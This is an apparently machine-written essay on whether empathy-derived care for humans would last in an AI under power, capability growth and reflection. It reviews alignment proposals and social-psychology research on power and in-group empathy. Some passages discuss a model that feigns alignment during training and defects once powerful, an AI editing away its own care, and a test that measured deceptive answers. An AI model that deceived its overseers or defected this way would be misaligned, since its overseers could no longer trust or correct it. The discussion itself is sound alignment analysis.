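# Whether empathy-based care for humans would last in an AI under power, capability growth and reflection

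## What is care that grows from empathy, and what would it take for it to last?

Empathy-derived care is concern for others' welfare that first arose from sharing or simulating their feelings. For example, a small child cries because another child is crying, and years later the same person minds when strangers suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before that, people mostly spoke of "sympathy".

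The question matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue aims people would endorse, because if humans can no longer control a very capable system, its treatment of them will depend largely on what it cares about. Humans are the best-studied case of capable minds that often care about others, so some researchers hope to copy in AI whatever makes humans care. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) thought an empathic AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity for a trivial goal. He added that much of human history is war even though people have empathy.

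### Feeling, knowing and caring

Suppose a swindler phones a widow and pretends to be from her bank. He hears that she is frightened, guesses that she is ashamed of not understanding online banking, and uses both feelings to get her password. He is good at perspective-taking, which is working out what someone else sees, knows, wants or feels, but he doesn't care what happens to her. Her sister, sitting beside her, senses her fear and becomes frightened too. This is affective empathy, which is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. It may lead the sister to help, or only to leave the room. A clerk at the real bank has taken forty such calls this week and feels little, but stays two hours late to get the money back. The clerk cares about the widow, meaning that her welfare matters to the clerk for its own sake.

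Psychologists often use other names for these distinctions, usually calling perspective-taking "cognitive empathy". *Empathy During Crises* (2025) describes the primatologist Frans de Waal's version, which separates emotional contagion, sympathetic concern and perspective-taking. Studies link sympathetic concern to helping, though it need not involve any shared feeling. *The Nature of Empathy* adds a distinction that fits the sister's case, between distress on one's own account and concern for the other person.

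*Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two meta-analyses that found psychopathic people have deficits in both affective empathy and cognitive empathy, the ability to read minds, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy. This contradicts a common theory that they lack affective empathy but read minds normally. A literature review, *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* (2023), found a negative correlation between psychopathy and cognitive empathy in about 90% of the studies it covered. So someone like the swindler, who reads everyone perfectly and cares about no one, is mostly a conceptual case, at least among humans.

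Understanding other minds without caring about them may be normal among machines. Millidge argues that any strong enough predictive learner will come to model other minds because doing so improves its predictions, but that nothing in this process makes it care. His example is AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that maximizes a fixed goal. It would simulate a person's mind to exploit them and feel nothing at their distress. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, found something that looks similar in language models, which did well on standard tests of cognitive empathy but scored below humans on affective empathy. However, a language model's answers to a test about feelings are weak evidence of what drives its behaviour.

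### Three proposed routes

One proposal is to train for self-other overlap, the degree to which a mind represents others with the same internal states it uses for itself. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small language model, Mistral 7B, on pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, "Bob" plans the theft and the model must suggest a room to him. Training pushed the model's outputs on the two prompts closer together. In the test, the model wants a valuable object and a burglar asks which room the object is in. The share of deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, though in a separate escape-room scenario it only fell from 100% to about 95%. These results measure deception, so they don't show whether the model cares about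 others. A model that directs a burglar to the valuables because it no longer separates the burglar's case from its own has become more honest, but it may not care about the burglar.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, would instead build a reward for others' welfare into the system. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a rough account of how a circuit in the human hypothalamus and brainstem produces such a reward. When the brain registers that one is thinking of another person, attention withdraws from one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. The circuit treats whatever feeling the cortex produces in that gap as a reading of the other person's state and converts it into reward or punishment. An innate friend-or-enemy setting determines which, so that a friend's pain feels bad and an enemy's feels good. *Social drives 1* (2025) separates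 two of the resulting signals. Sympathy Reward tracks how well others seem to be doing, while Approval Reward tracks how they seem to regard oneself. Byrnes holds that Approval Reward also underlies pride and norm-following. Byrnes calls the specific circuits speculative, but works them out because someone may one day build a general AI on brain-like algorithms, and its designers would then need to know what to build in.

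Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tried a very small version of the built-in route. Two simulated agents each have high or low energy, and only one of them has food, which it can eat or pass on. That agent learns to keep its "drive", a penalty for low energy, as small as it can. When it could merely observe its partner's energy, it rarely passed any food. When the designers coupled the two,

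$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}},$$

it shared, and both survived for long stretches. An agent with the coupling but no sight of the partner's state handed over food far too often; one with both tended to pass it when the partner was low. The failure of mere observation follows almost directly from the setup, since an agent that gains only from its own energy has no reason to act on what it sees. But that is exactly the swindler's position.

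In Millidge's own account, empathy can arise without a special circuit. A learning agent experiences reward in only a few of the situations it can imagine, so it trains a reward model to estimate how good an unfamiliar situation would be. The reward model bases its estimate on the agent's internal description of the situation. If "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have nearly the same description, a reward model that learned from the agent's own pain will also rate hers as bad. Avoiding this entirely would take two copies of every concept, one for oneself and one for others, which is wasteful. This kind of empathy would be accidental, and it is disputed whether further learning would correct it.

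### One value among several

None of these routes would make care the only thing an AI wants. Shard theory, a hypothesis by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner about how human values form, gives a useful picture of what might result. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and pulls towards one kind of outcome. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how a friend's smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. After enough such events, a "friendship" shard forms and favours plans involving the friend whenever the friend comes to mind.

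Other shards motivate the person to seek food, status or sleep. What the person does depends on which shards are active and how strongly each one influences behaviour. If an AI's care for humans takes this form, asking whether the AI "is caring" is a bit too coarse. More useful questions are which situations activate the care, which other shards are active at the same time, and how the AI resolves conflicts between them. Whether trained networks contain shards in this sense is still an empirical question, but the picture doesn't need to be exactly right to be useful here.

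### Three pressures

Power is control over what happens to others without being constrained by their rewards, punishments or resistance. Capability growth is an increase in what a system knows and can predict or do. Reflection is when an agent examines its own values, and it includes any revision that follows. These often occur together, but they don't have to. An heir can gain a throne overnight without learning anything, a model can learn a lot of chemistry inside a sealed test environment without gaining control over anyone, and a prisoner can rethink their values without gaining any power.

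Power, capability growth and reflection also affect care in different ways. Power changes the incentives around it, because an agent may no longer benefit from being kind or face consequences for being cruel. Capability growth changes the concepts that care attaches to and gives the agent new options that compete with it. Reflection leads the agent to question whether it should care at all. A person who concludes that pity is irrational will probably still feel it the next morning, whereas an AI with access to its own training might be able to remove it. A value has reflective stability if the agent keeps it after examining it and gaining the means to change it.

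Behaviour alone can mislead about which of these is at work. *Self-Other Overlap* (AE Studio, 2024) asks whether a model that looks aligned in training will defect once it "gathers enough power". If it did, power might have worn away care that the model really had, which would be a failure of care to last. Or the model might never have cared, so that no care was lost and power only made it safe to stop pretending.

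### Four ways of failing

Care can stop being triggered, attach to the wrong beings, lose out to other motives, or vanish from the agent altogether.

Byrnes lists several reasons people may not feel sympathy for someone who is suffering. They may not be thinking of the sufferer at all, or may see a body without viscerally registering a person. They may class the sufferer as unimportant or as an enemy, or wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine. Sympathy itself gives people a motive to ignore suffering, since feeling another's pain is unpleasant and looking away ends the feeling. The capacity for sympathy may still be there in all these cases. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a brain-imaging study in which Meffert and colleagues showed adults with psychopathy clips of a hand being hurt. The participants' brain responses while simply watching did not significantly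 overlap with their responses to their own pain, but when they were told to imagine what the person felt, the overlap was similar to that of the comparison group. This overlap doesn't show that they cared about the person, but the pattern is what one would expect if the mechanism worked and simply watching did not activate it.

Care can also be easily triggered but directed at the wrong things. Byrnes gives the silly example of a campaign for the welfare of teddy bears. An AI might similarly care about simulated people, or about other AI systems that it represents as more like itself, while leaving actual humans outside its moral circle (the beings whose welfare it takes into account for their own sake). More attention would not fix this, because the AI would be attending closely to the wrong things.

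In another simulation, care was present but often too weak to change what the agent did. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing task with a hand-written controller that adds the partner's distress to the agent's own with a weight λ. In a one-step choice between eating and passing, the agent switched to passing only at a λ of about 0.91. Below that, the partner's distress entered the calculation but did not change the choice, so an observer could not have told weak care from none. In a longer task, where the agent had to fetch the food and carry it across a corridor, a λ of 0.25 was enough when staying alive took little energy. When it took a medium or high amount, no value up to 1.0 produced any helping. Sanyal treats this as a limit on what was feasible, so some of those rescues may have been impossible in the time available, rather than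 possible but too draining.

Removal is the hardest failure to undo. Later training might erase the care, or the agent might decide it doesn't want the care and edit it out. Neglected care can come back when someone draws attention to the sufferer, and outweighed care can come back when helping requires giving up less, but neither change restores care that has been removed.

### When the feeling fades

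Care that grows from empathy can later stop depending on it. Suppose a man starts visiting an elderly neighbour because he can't bear to see her lonely. Ten years later, he no longer feels that distress and is often bored, but he still goes every Sunday because he promised, he is used to it, and he thinks her life matters.

In Sanyal's agent, by contrast, switching off the coupling reduced helping from every run to none, although the planner and the available actions stayed the same. An AI whose care worked like that would lose it whenever anything disturbed the empathy mechanism. If the care had become a commitment of its own, it might continue even after the mechanism decayed.

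Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that it would. On this account a desire persists only while it captures a real, lasting pattern in the reward signal, and otherwise the brain promptly unlearns it. The Sunday visitor must then still be getting something out of it, perhaps the neighbour's pleasure, perhaps pride in being the sort of man who turns up. A lot hangs on whether the agent goes on learning from reward. Byrnes is describing brains, which update all the time. A system whose weights stay fixed after training could keep a value long after its source had gone, simply because nothing acts to erase it. One that learns on the job for years would need something to keep feeding the value. (Commitment has a weakness of its own, too: the visitor may go on bringing cake that his neighbour can no longer eat.)

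### From people to machines

Most of the evidence on how care fails comes from humans, and a human failure predicts an AI failure only if its cause is also present in the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied this reasoning to power in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they seek power for the good of the tribe, and then to exploit it once they have it, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. He therefore called corruption by power "a specific biological adaptation" and thought it would not appear by itself in the code of a well-designed AI.

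The principle seems right, but its application is shakier. The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and the essay imagines a mind that its designers wrote deliberately. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a good deal about how powerful people behave, and anyone who followed Byrnes's plan would be copying human social machinery on purpose. Each cause therefore has to be considered separately. The friend-or-enemy switch, if it exists, is a specific product of evolution, and an AI might well lack it unless its makers put it in or training happened to produce something similar. But Millidge predicts that any agent whose empathy comes from a generalizing reward model will share the human tendency to feel more for those who resemble oneself. A bodiless system in a data centre may not resemble humans very closely, though training on human text could narrow the gap.

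Human compassion may last partly for reasons that an AI might lack. Byrnes finds it puzzling that people ever keep looking at a suffering friend when looking away would feel better. He thinks part of the answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being someone others would admire for their compassion. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would have the motive to look away without this reason to keep looking.

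## Does power make people pay less attention to other minds?

If people keep looking at a suffering friend partly because they want others to think well of them, someone with less need of others' good opinion may look away sooner. Many psychologists have suspected that power has roughly this effect. In 2006 Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld published *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, and the Association for Psychological Science announced in *Study gives us a new perspective on the powerful* that having power is itself an obstacle to understanding how others see things. In KMUW's *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013), the neuroscientist Sukhvinder Obhi says that people who get a promotion can become a little less friendly to those beneath them because power fundamentally changes how the brain operates.

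A boss can fail to think about what an employee knows or feels, think about it and get it wrong, or get it right and not care. The popular claim that power makes people pay less attention to other minds covers all three. Most experiments test only one, and their results don't all agree.

### The 2006 experiments

Galinsky's team mostly created "power" with a short writing task. Some participants described a time when they had power over someone else, and others described a time when someone had power over them. Psychologists call this a recall manipulation, and they hope the memory brings back the feeling of power long enough to affect what the participant does next.

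In the best-known experiment, 57 students did a task of this kind and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own side, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or to read correctly to an onlooker. A third of the high-power students drew it from their own side, compared with 12% of the low-power students. The sample was small, so this gap reflects the choices of only a few students.

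Two further experiments tested whether people allow for what someone else doesn't know. In one, 42 undergraduates imagined having a bad meal with a colleague at a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing, so the best guess was that the friend would take it as sincere. Students rated how the friend would interpret the email, with higher numbers meaning "more sincere". The average was 3.74 among high-power students and 4.84 among low-power students. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is large for social psychology, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.41. The other experiment, which also involved a message, showed a difference in the same direction.

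In the emotion experiment, people tried to identify the feelings shown in photographs of faces, and the high-power group made more mistakes than a control group. The control group matters because a gap between high-power and low-power people could arise entirely from people who feel powerless becoming unusually watchful, with no effect of power itself. Finally, in a correlational questionnaire study, people who reported having more power also reported less perspective-taking. This study needed no writing task, but it relied on self-reports and can't show whether the power or the lower perspective-taking came first.

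### What happened when others tried again

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. They mainly wanted to know whether psychology experiments work better early in the semester than late, so they tested ten known effects at the universities and seven of them, including this one, online. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and they thank Galinsky and Inesi for suggestions on the design.

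Among 2,969 participants, the high-power group averaged 3.75 on the scale and the low-power group averaged 3.80. The effect was 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. The top of that interval is about a sixth of a point, compared with the original difference of 1.1 points. About one sample in twenty showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction.

The high-power average is almost identical in the two studies (3.74 and 3.75), but the low-power group's better performance did not replicate. The matching averages may be a coincidence, since the two populations differed, but they fit badly with the idea that power made anyone perform worse in 2006. If anything, the original low-power students were unusually good at remembering what the friend didn't know.

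Participants may have rushed through the half-hour session of unrelated tasks and never come to feel powerful. However, Ebersole and colleagues found no larger effect among people who wrote longer descriptions. The same sessions also easily reproduced the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word like "red" when it is printed in blue. That rules out the worst inattention, though the Stroop effect is robust enough to appear even when participants are fairly bored.

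The forehead experiment has also replicated poorly. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 means that power made no difference to how people drew the letter. The 2006 percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6. Inverting the new ratio, in case the two teams counted in opposite directions, raises the upper limit of the interval only to about 1.8. The new results are therefore compatible with a modest effect, but not with one as large as the original.

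FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a registry of replications, lists *Many Labs 3* as the only replication of the 2006 paper and marks it as failed. Nobody seems to have repeated the emotion-recognition experiment on anything like the scale of the restaurant one, so its result is as uncertain as the restaurant result was before 2016.

### The argument about easy memories

Galinsky, Rucker and Magee (2016) replied to *Many Labs 3* in a two-page commentary, *Power and Perspective-Taking*. A year later, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), including Galinsky and Rucker, defended the recall method more fully in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They propose that people take the ease of remembering as evidence about themselves. Someone who immediately remembers being in charge concludes that they are the sort of person who has power, but someone who struggles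 to recall an example may conclude the opposite, in which case the task backfires.

They ran four online experiments. In three of them, participants wrote about having or lacking power and later rated how easily the memory had come. When it came easily, power made people more confident, slower to move out when a landlord asked, and more willing to speed when late for an appointment. When it was hard to recall, these effects disappeared or tended to reverse. The fourth experiment, with 202 people, controlled the difficulty by asking for either two examples or eight. The high-power group was much more confident than the low-power group after giving two examples (5.26 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale), but the groups barely differed after giving eight (4.76 against 4.62).

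The argument is reasonable, and the fourth experiment tests it well, but it has some problems as a defence of the 2006 findings. None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking. In the landlord and speeding experiments, power had no reliable effect on people who found remembering about as easy as the average participant did, and on average participants found it fairly easy. So if Lammers and colleagues are right, an ordinary group of volunteers will often show little or no overall effect. *Many Labs 3* found just that, but the large effect among 42 undergraduates then becomes hard to explain.

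They suggest that students might struggle to recall being powerful during finals week, when professors are deciding their grades. This is a fair guess, but *Many Labs 3* collected data across the semester and found little sign that timing changed any of its experimental effects. A large repeat of the restaurant task that also measures ease of recall would settle the matter.

Another concern is that participants who have just written an essay about power can guess what the researcher is studying and play along. Sturm and Antonakis (2014) raised this about recall manipulations in general in *Interpersonal Power*. Lammers's team reply that participants who had to produce eight examples had the most reason to guess, but showed the weakest effect. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the concern, although these participants may have guessed the purpose and been too irritated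 by the effort of finding eight examples to play along.

### Less distress, and a hand squeezing a ball

How people respond to someone in pain matters more to the question of whether care lasts than how they read a sarcastic email. In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues measured how much power students generally felt they had, then put them in pairs to tell each other face to face about something that had caused them suffering. Listeners with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. They also showed more of the involuntary bodily regulation that keeps an emotion in check.

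Differences in the listeners' mood beforehand or in how accurately they read the speaker didn't explain this. The most likely explanation was that people with a higher sense of power were less motivated to form a bond with the speaker. These listeners seem to have had normal perspective-taking but weaker affective empathy and concern, so they understood the suffering about as well as anyone else but felt less about it.

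This is the human result that should worry anyone hoping for lasting care, but it has two limits. First, Van Kleef's team measured people's sense of power and did not assign it. People who feel little for strangers might come to feel powerful because other people's troubles don't weigh on them, or a third trait, such as emotional stability, might produce both. Second, the listeners could do little for the speaker. Someone who stays calm in front of a crying stranger may be just as willing to help, or more so, like the bank clerk who felt little and stayed late.

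Obhi's claim about the brain comes from an experiment published in 2014 with Jeremy Hogeveen and Michael Inzlicht. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, participants wrote about having power, being under someone's power, or the previous day. They then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the motor area of their brains. Such a pulse makes a hand muscle twitch, and the twitch tends to be larger when a person is watching someone else use the same muscle. Researchers call this effect motor resonance and treat it as a sign that the brain is partly mirroring the other person. The high-power group showed less of it than the low-power group.

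The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reports that scientists wanted a repeat with more participants. A more basic problem with using the result here is that nobody in the video is suffering, or even feeling anything in particular, and a person can resonate with a squeezing hand without caring about its owner. The experiment also relied on the same kind of writing task that had no measurable effect on nearly 3,000 people in *Many Labs 3*. I would not put much weight on it. The claim that "power changes the brain" adds little, since every psychological effect involves a change in the brain.

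### When power improves accuracy

Unlike Galinsky's team, Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues (2009) found that power made people better at judging others. Their four experiments induced power in different ways, including an assigned role, words associated with power and a recalled memory. In the experiment that asked participants to identify with a particular kind of leader, those who took on an empathic style did better than those who took on an egoistic one. One of the four experiments used much the same recall task as the 2006 studies. When small experiments with similar methods get opposite results, a likely reason is that the average effect is close to zero and the results reflect noise, though differences between the participants could also explain it.

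Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu (2015) did a meta-analysis of research on social rank and accuracy in reading other people. People with higher socioeconomic status did better on standard tests of this skill. People whom experimenters had put in a higher position were better at remembering what others said. A dominant personality made no overall difference, but the type of dominance did. In her review *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2017) notes that the results look worse for the powerful in studies where two people interact live.

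Live interaction is in one way the most realistic test, but accuracy in a conversation depends on both people. If subordinates hide their irritation from the boss, the boss will misread them however closely the boss is watching. Photographs avoid this problem because the face in a photograph doesn't change according to who is looking at it. Live studies may therefore partly measure how guarded subordinates are around power, which matters a great deal in an office, rather than how much attention powerful people pay.

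A later review, *Power and Social Information Processing*, concludes that people with power are neither more nor less accurate about others overall, but they tend to stereotype more, project their own characteristics onto others and see others as less human. Their accuracy seems to depend on whether they think of their power as a responsibility or an opportunity. Seeing it as a responsibility is associated with better judgement. Self-esteem may matter too. Fatovic, in *448 Power and Perspective-Taking*, summarizes a 2020 study by Yinan Wang, who had 100 students describe having more or less power than their roommates and looked for conditions under which power increases perspective-taking.

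### The goals people bring with them

In one experiment, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) brought students into a professor's office and gave some of them power, without mentioning it, by seating them in the professor's chair. The others sat in the visitor's chair. Each student chose which tasks to do and left the rest for another participant. The researchers already knew which students were "communal" in their relationships, meaning that they paid attention to what others needed, and which were "exchange"-oriented, meaning that they kept track of who owed what. In the professor's chair, the communal students became more considerate and the exchange-oriented students more self-interested.

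Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found something similar for moral identity, which is how central being moral is to someone's sense of self. In their laboratory game, participants drew points from a shared pool that could run out if they took too much. Among people who had just written about having power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points out of a possible ten, while those with a strong one took about 5.5.

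Guinote reports the same pattern when people's goals come from the situation rather than their personality. Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park simulated people-centred and product-centred organizations, and found that power-holders paid more attention to their subordinates in the people-centred ones. In 2003, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, who all later worked on the 2006 study, found that power made people more generous in tasks that called for generosity and more selfish in tasks that highlighted personal gain.

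The largest meta-analysis offers limited support for this. In *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), Tyler Sabey and colleagues combined 1,712 effect sizes from 269,534 participants. They tested the 2003 theory of Dacher Keltner, Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson that power turns people towards rewards and loosens their behaviour, while lack of power turns them towards threats and makes them hold back. The data supported the theory, and power influenced behaviour more through feelings than through thoughts. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), the review linked power both to helping others and to aggression, and Sabey compares power to caffeine, which enhances whatever would normally be there.

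However, the theory that Sabey's team tested concerns rewards, threats, mood and boldness. A person can become bolder without becoming less interested in other minds, so the meta-analysis doesn't restore confidence in the 2006 findings. A meta-analysis of published studies also carries over their flaws, and *Many Labs 3* shows how serious those flaws can be.

The same suspicion applies to the studies of goals, because showing that power affects two kinds of people differently takes a much larger sample than showing that it affects everyone the same way, and the early experiments were not large. Several teams found the same general pattern using different ways of giving people power and different measures of what they wanted, which supports the finding. But nobody has yet repeated the professor's chair experiment with thousands of people at many universities.

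### Why might power do any of this?

Susan Fiske, a social psychologist, proposed that people pay attention to those they depend on. An employee studies the boss's moods because the boss decides on promotions, but the boss has less reason to study the employee's. If this is right, attention should follow actual dependence rather than rank. A director who can't replace the only engineer who understands the billing system should pay close attention to that engineer. Guinote cites a consistent finding by Gruenfeld and colleagues that powerful people rated others more favourably when those others were useful for a current goal.

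Fiske's account also makes the failure of the restaurant experiment unsurprising. On this view, people pay attention to those they depend on, and spending five minutes writing about the summer they ran a tennis camp changes how powerful a student feels but not whom they depend on.

Control over people and freedom from them may affect attention to other minds differently. In *Social and Personal Power*, Joris Lammers and a colleague respond to Mayiwar and Lai's (2019) replication of an experiment in which participants recalled having one or the other. They argue that the two kinds of memory again led to different levels of stereotyping, and they attribute the weaker results to an unreliable measure. If dependence keeps people attentive, freedom from others should reduce attention more than control over them does, since a parent or a nurse can have plenty of control and still be closely tied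 to the person in their charge.

Fiske also suggests that powerful people are overloaded. A manager with forty subordinates can't think about each of them as much as each of them thinks about the manager. If overload is the reason, a busy junior clerk would be just as inattentive, and a powerful person with a free afternoon would be attentive. Overload surely explains some of what happens in real organizations, but it doesn't explain the inattention of van Kleef's listeners, who had one person to listen to and nothing else to do. Guinote also describes experiments in which powerful participants were less distractible than powerless ones, which suggests that powerful people have enough attention and direct it at the task. When researchers asked business managers in 15 countries about their goals, growth of the business came first every time.

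Guinote's own explanation is that power makes people pursue their active goals more strongly, whether those goals come from personality, role or situation. Unlike the other two accounts, it does not predict that power changes people in one general direction. Power should make a caring person act more caringly and a greedy person more greedily, and the same person could change in either direction depending on the job. Of the three accounts, only this one would predict the results that Chen's and DeCelles's teams found.

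This account can explain any behavior, because a powerful person's kindness or cruelty can always be attributed to goals he already had. It can be tested only when researchers measure or set the goals before they hand out the power, as Chen's team did. It also leaves open what most people's strongest goals are. In one study that Guinote cites, high-ranking five-year-olds gave fewer stickers to a child in need than low-ranking children did, whether their rank came from their own dominance or was assigned by the experimenters. If common impulses are a bit selfish, strengthening them will make the average person with power more selfish, even though power has no built-in tendency to corrupt.

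These explanations can also be true together. Ordinary people are considerate partly because they want to stay on good terms with those they need. When they no longer need others, they lose one reason to pay attention to them. They then act on their other goals with fewer obstacles, and become careless or kind depending on whether they had any other reason to care.

### How much of the popular claim survives?

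The headline claim that briefly feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing things from another's side has mostly not held up. The restaurant effect is too small to matter if it exists, and the forehead effect is much smaller than first reported. The broader claim that powerful people misread others isn't supported either, at least as a general rule. Van Kleef's finding that people who feel powerful are less moved by another person's distress still stands, but it is a correlation that needs to be replicated. The best guess at present seems to be that power brings out what people already want, which would mean the outcome depends on the person and the setting.

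This evidence doesn't show that people can be trusted with great power. In *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, a meta-analysis of 154 studies, Wei and Jiao (2024) separate power that comes from a position from the sense of having influence. Most of the experiments above created only the sense. None gave anyone control over another person's life with no risk of punishment, and no ethics board would allow it. History has examples of such power, but rulers are a selected group. Many wanted power badly before they had it, and many were afraid of losing it. Guinote reports that people in authority tend to become harsher when they feel their power is under threat, so insecurity may explain some of the apparent effect of power.

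The two leading explanations suggest checking different things in an AI. If people pay attention to others because they depend on them, then an AI's considerate behavior while it needs human approval is weak evidence of how it would behave without that need. If power strengthens existing goals, then what matters is how strong the AI's care is compared with everything else it wants. An AI with weak care and a strong drive to finish its tasks could neglect people badly without having been corrupted.

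## Whom does human empathy leave out?

If power mostly strengthens what people already want, it matters whose welfare they cared about before they gained it. People tend to feel more empathy for a team-mate than for a rival, and more for a chimpanzee than for a scallop. Psychologists call the people someone treats as their own kind the in-group, and other people an out-group.

An out-group member may be unlike the observer, unfamiliar to them, on a different team, or in competition with them. Real conflicts usually combine all four, which makes it hard to tell which of them reduces empathy. Getting to know people should help if the cause is unfamiliarity, but if it is rivalry, two groups could know each other extremely well and still enjoy each other's suffering.

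### A rival's pain

Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, scanned football fans' brains while the fans watched a man in pain who supported either their team or a rival. The fans could then reduce his pain by taking some of it themselves.

When the man supported their own team, the best predictor of helping was activity in the anterior insula, a brain area that responds to both one's own pain and other people's, together with the concern fans said they felt. When he supported the rival team, the best predictor of *not* helping was activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, together with a low opinion of him. Some fans seem to have had a motive against helping, since if they had simply been indifferent to rivals, one would expect weak insula activity to be the best predictor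 of refusing. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy switch would produce this pattern, but the nucleus accumbens responds to many things besides enjoyment, so its activity doesn't prove that anyone enjoyed the man's pain.

*Us Versus Them* (Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske, 2011) studied fans of the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees, two baseball teams with a long rivalry. Fans reported pleasure when the rival failed to score, even against a third team, and their reward-related brain activity rose too. Those with more of this activity also expressed more desire to harm rival fans. However, the sample was 11 Red Sox fans and seven Yankees fans, according to PBS's *Inside the Mind of a Red Sox Fan*, and one or two unusual people can create or hide a correlation in a group that small. A later experiment, described in VCU News' *Us versus them* (2022), had a larger but still small sample of 35 male students.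 Those who were more aggressive towards someone presented as a student at a rival university showed more activity in reward regions while deciding how aggressive to be.

In *Intergroup Schadenfreude* (2015), the psychologist Mina Cikara thinks that pleasure at a rival's pain could teach people to be cruel. Most people dislike hurting others, but if a rival's pain repeatedly comes with pleasure, ordinary learning from reward might wear that dislike down. The effect could spread to people who merely belong to the rival group. Testing this would take an experiment that follows the same people over many rounds, which the studies of fans did not do. Cikara also distinguishes antipathy from indifference. Someone may cross the street to avoid a homeless man, but will rarely go out of their way to harass him.

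### Eagles and Rattlers

Sports fans choose their teams and have years of grudges. To remove that history, Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, invented two teams, the Eagles and the Rattlers. They told American volunteers that a short personality questionnaire would decide their team, but actually assigned them at random. Some volunteers learned that only the first team to finish 100 puzzles would win a small bonus. Others learned that each team could earn its own bonus, and the rest that the two teams would earn one together.

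Everyone then read about minor events in the lives of other players, such as eating a really good sandwich or getting soaked by a taxi driving through a puddle. They rated how good and how bad each event made them feel. None of the events had any bearing on the puzzles. These are the differences between people's feelings about their own team and about the other one, in standard deviations:

| Response | Teams competing | Teams independent | Teams cooperating |
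|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling worse about bad luck on one's own team | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Feeling better about good luck on one's own team | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| More pleasure at bad luck on the other team | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| More displeasure at good luck on the other team | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A few minutes and about a dollar were enough to make people enjoy a stranger getting soaked slightly more if the stranger was a rival. The effect was weaker when people were on separate teams but not competing, and cooperation removed most of it. Differences of 0.12 or less are too small to distinguish from zero.

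The study probably overstates the benefit of cooperation, though, because the researchers excluded 74 of their 320 volunteers for misremembering how the teams were related. Of those 74, 72 had read that the teams were independent or cooperating, and nearly all of the 72 remembered a competition instead. The cooperating condition therefore kept only people who had understood that the teams were cooperating. Real groups also include people like those excluded, who seem to assume that any two teams are competing.

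In a further version, 57 people in a competition rated how each event made the *player* feel, and the bias disappeared. People understood that a rival minds being soaked as much as a team-mate does, but they felt less bad for the rival. As with van Kleef's powerful listeners, affective empathy fell but perspective-taking did not.

The next experiment added players who supposedly fitted neither team's personality profile. Its 48 participants felt as bad for these outsiders as for their own team-mates (the difference was 0.04 standard deviations) and about half a standard deviation less bad for rivals. The outsiders weren't members of the group or, as far as anyone knew, similar to it, so the drop in empathy came from rivalry and not from non-membership alone. This doesn't mean that groups generally treat outsiders fairly. Cikara notes that even when groups aren't in conflict, people give more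 money and other resources to their own side, mainly because they favour it and not because they dislike everyone else.

People may still feel less sympathy for rivals who have stopped being a threat. In another experiment, 49 people learned halfway through that their team had won. Afterwards, rivals' bad luck still bothered them less than team-mates' did, by 0.40 standard deviations, and this bias had not detectably dropped. The sample was small and the victory only minutes old, so sympathy might still recover slowly. But the result is a reason to doubt that the winner of a conflict will become kind simply because it no longer has anything to fear.

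### More empathy, or a smaller gap?

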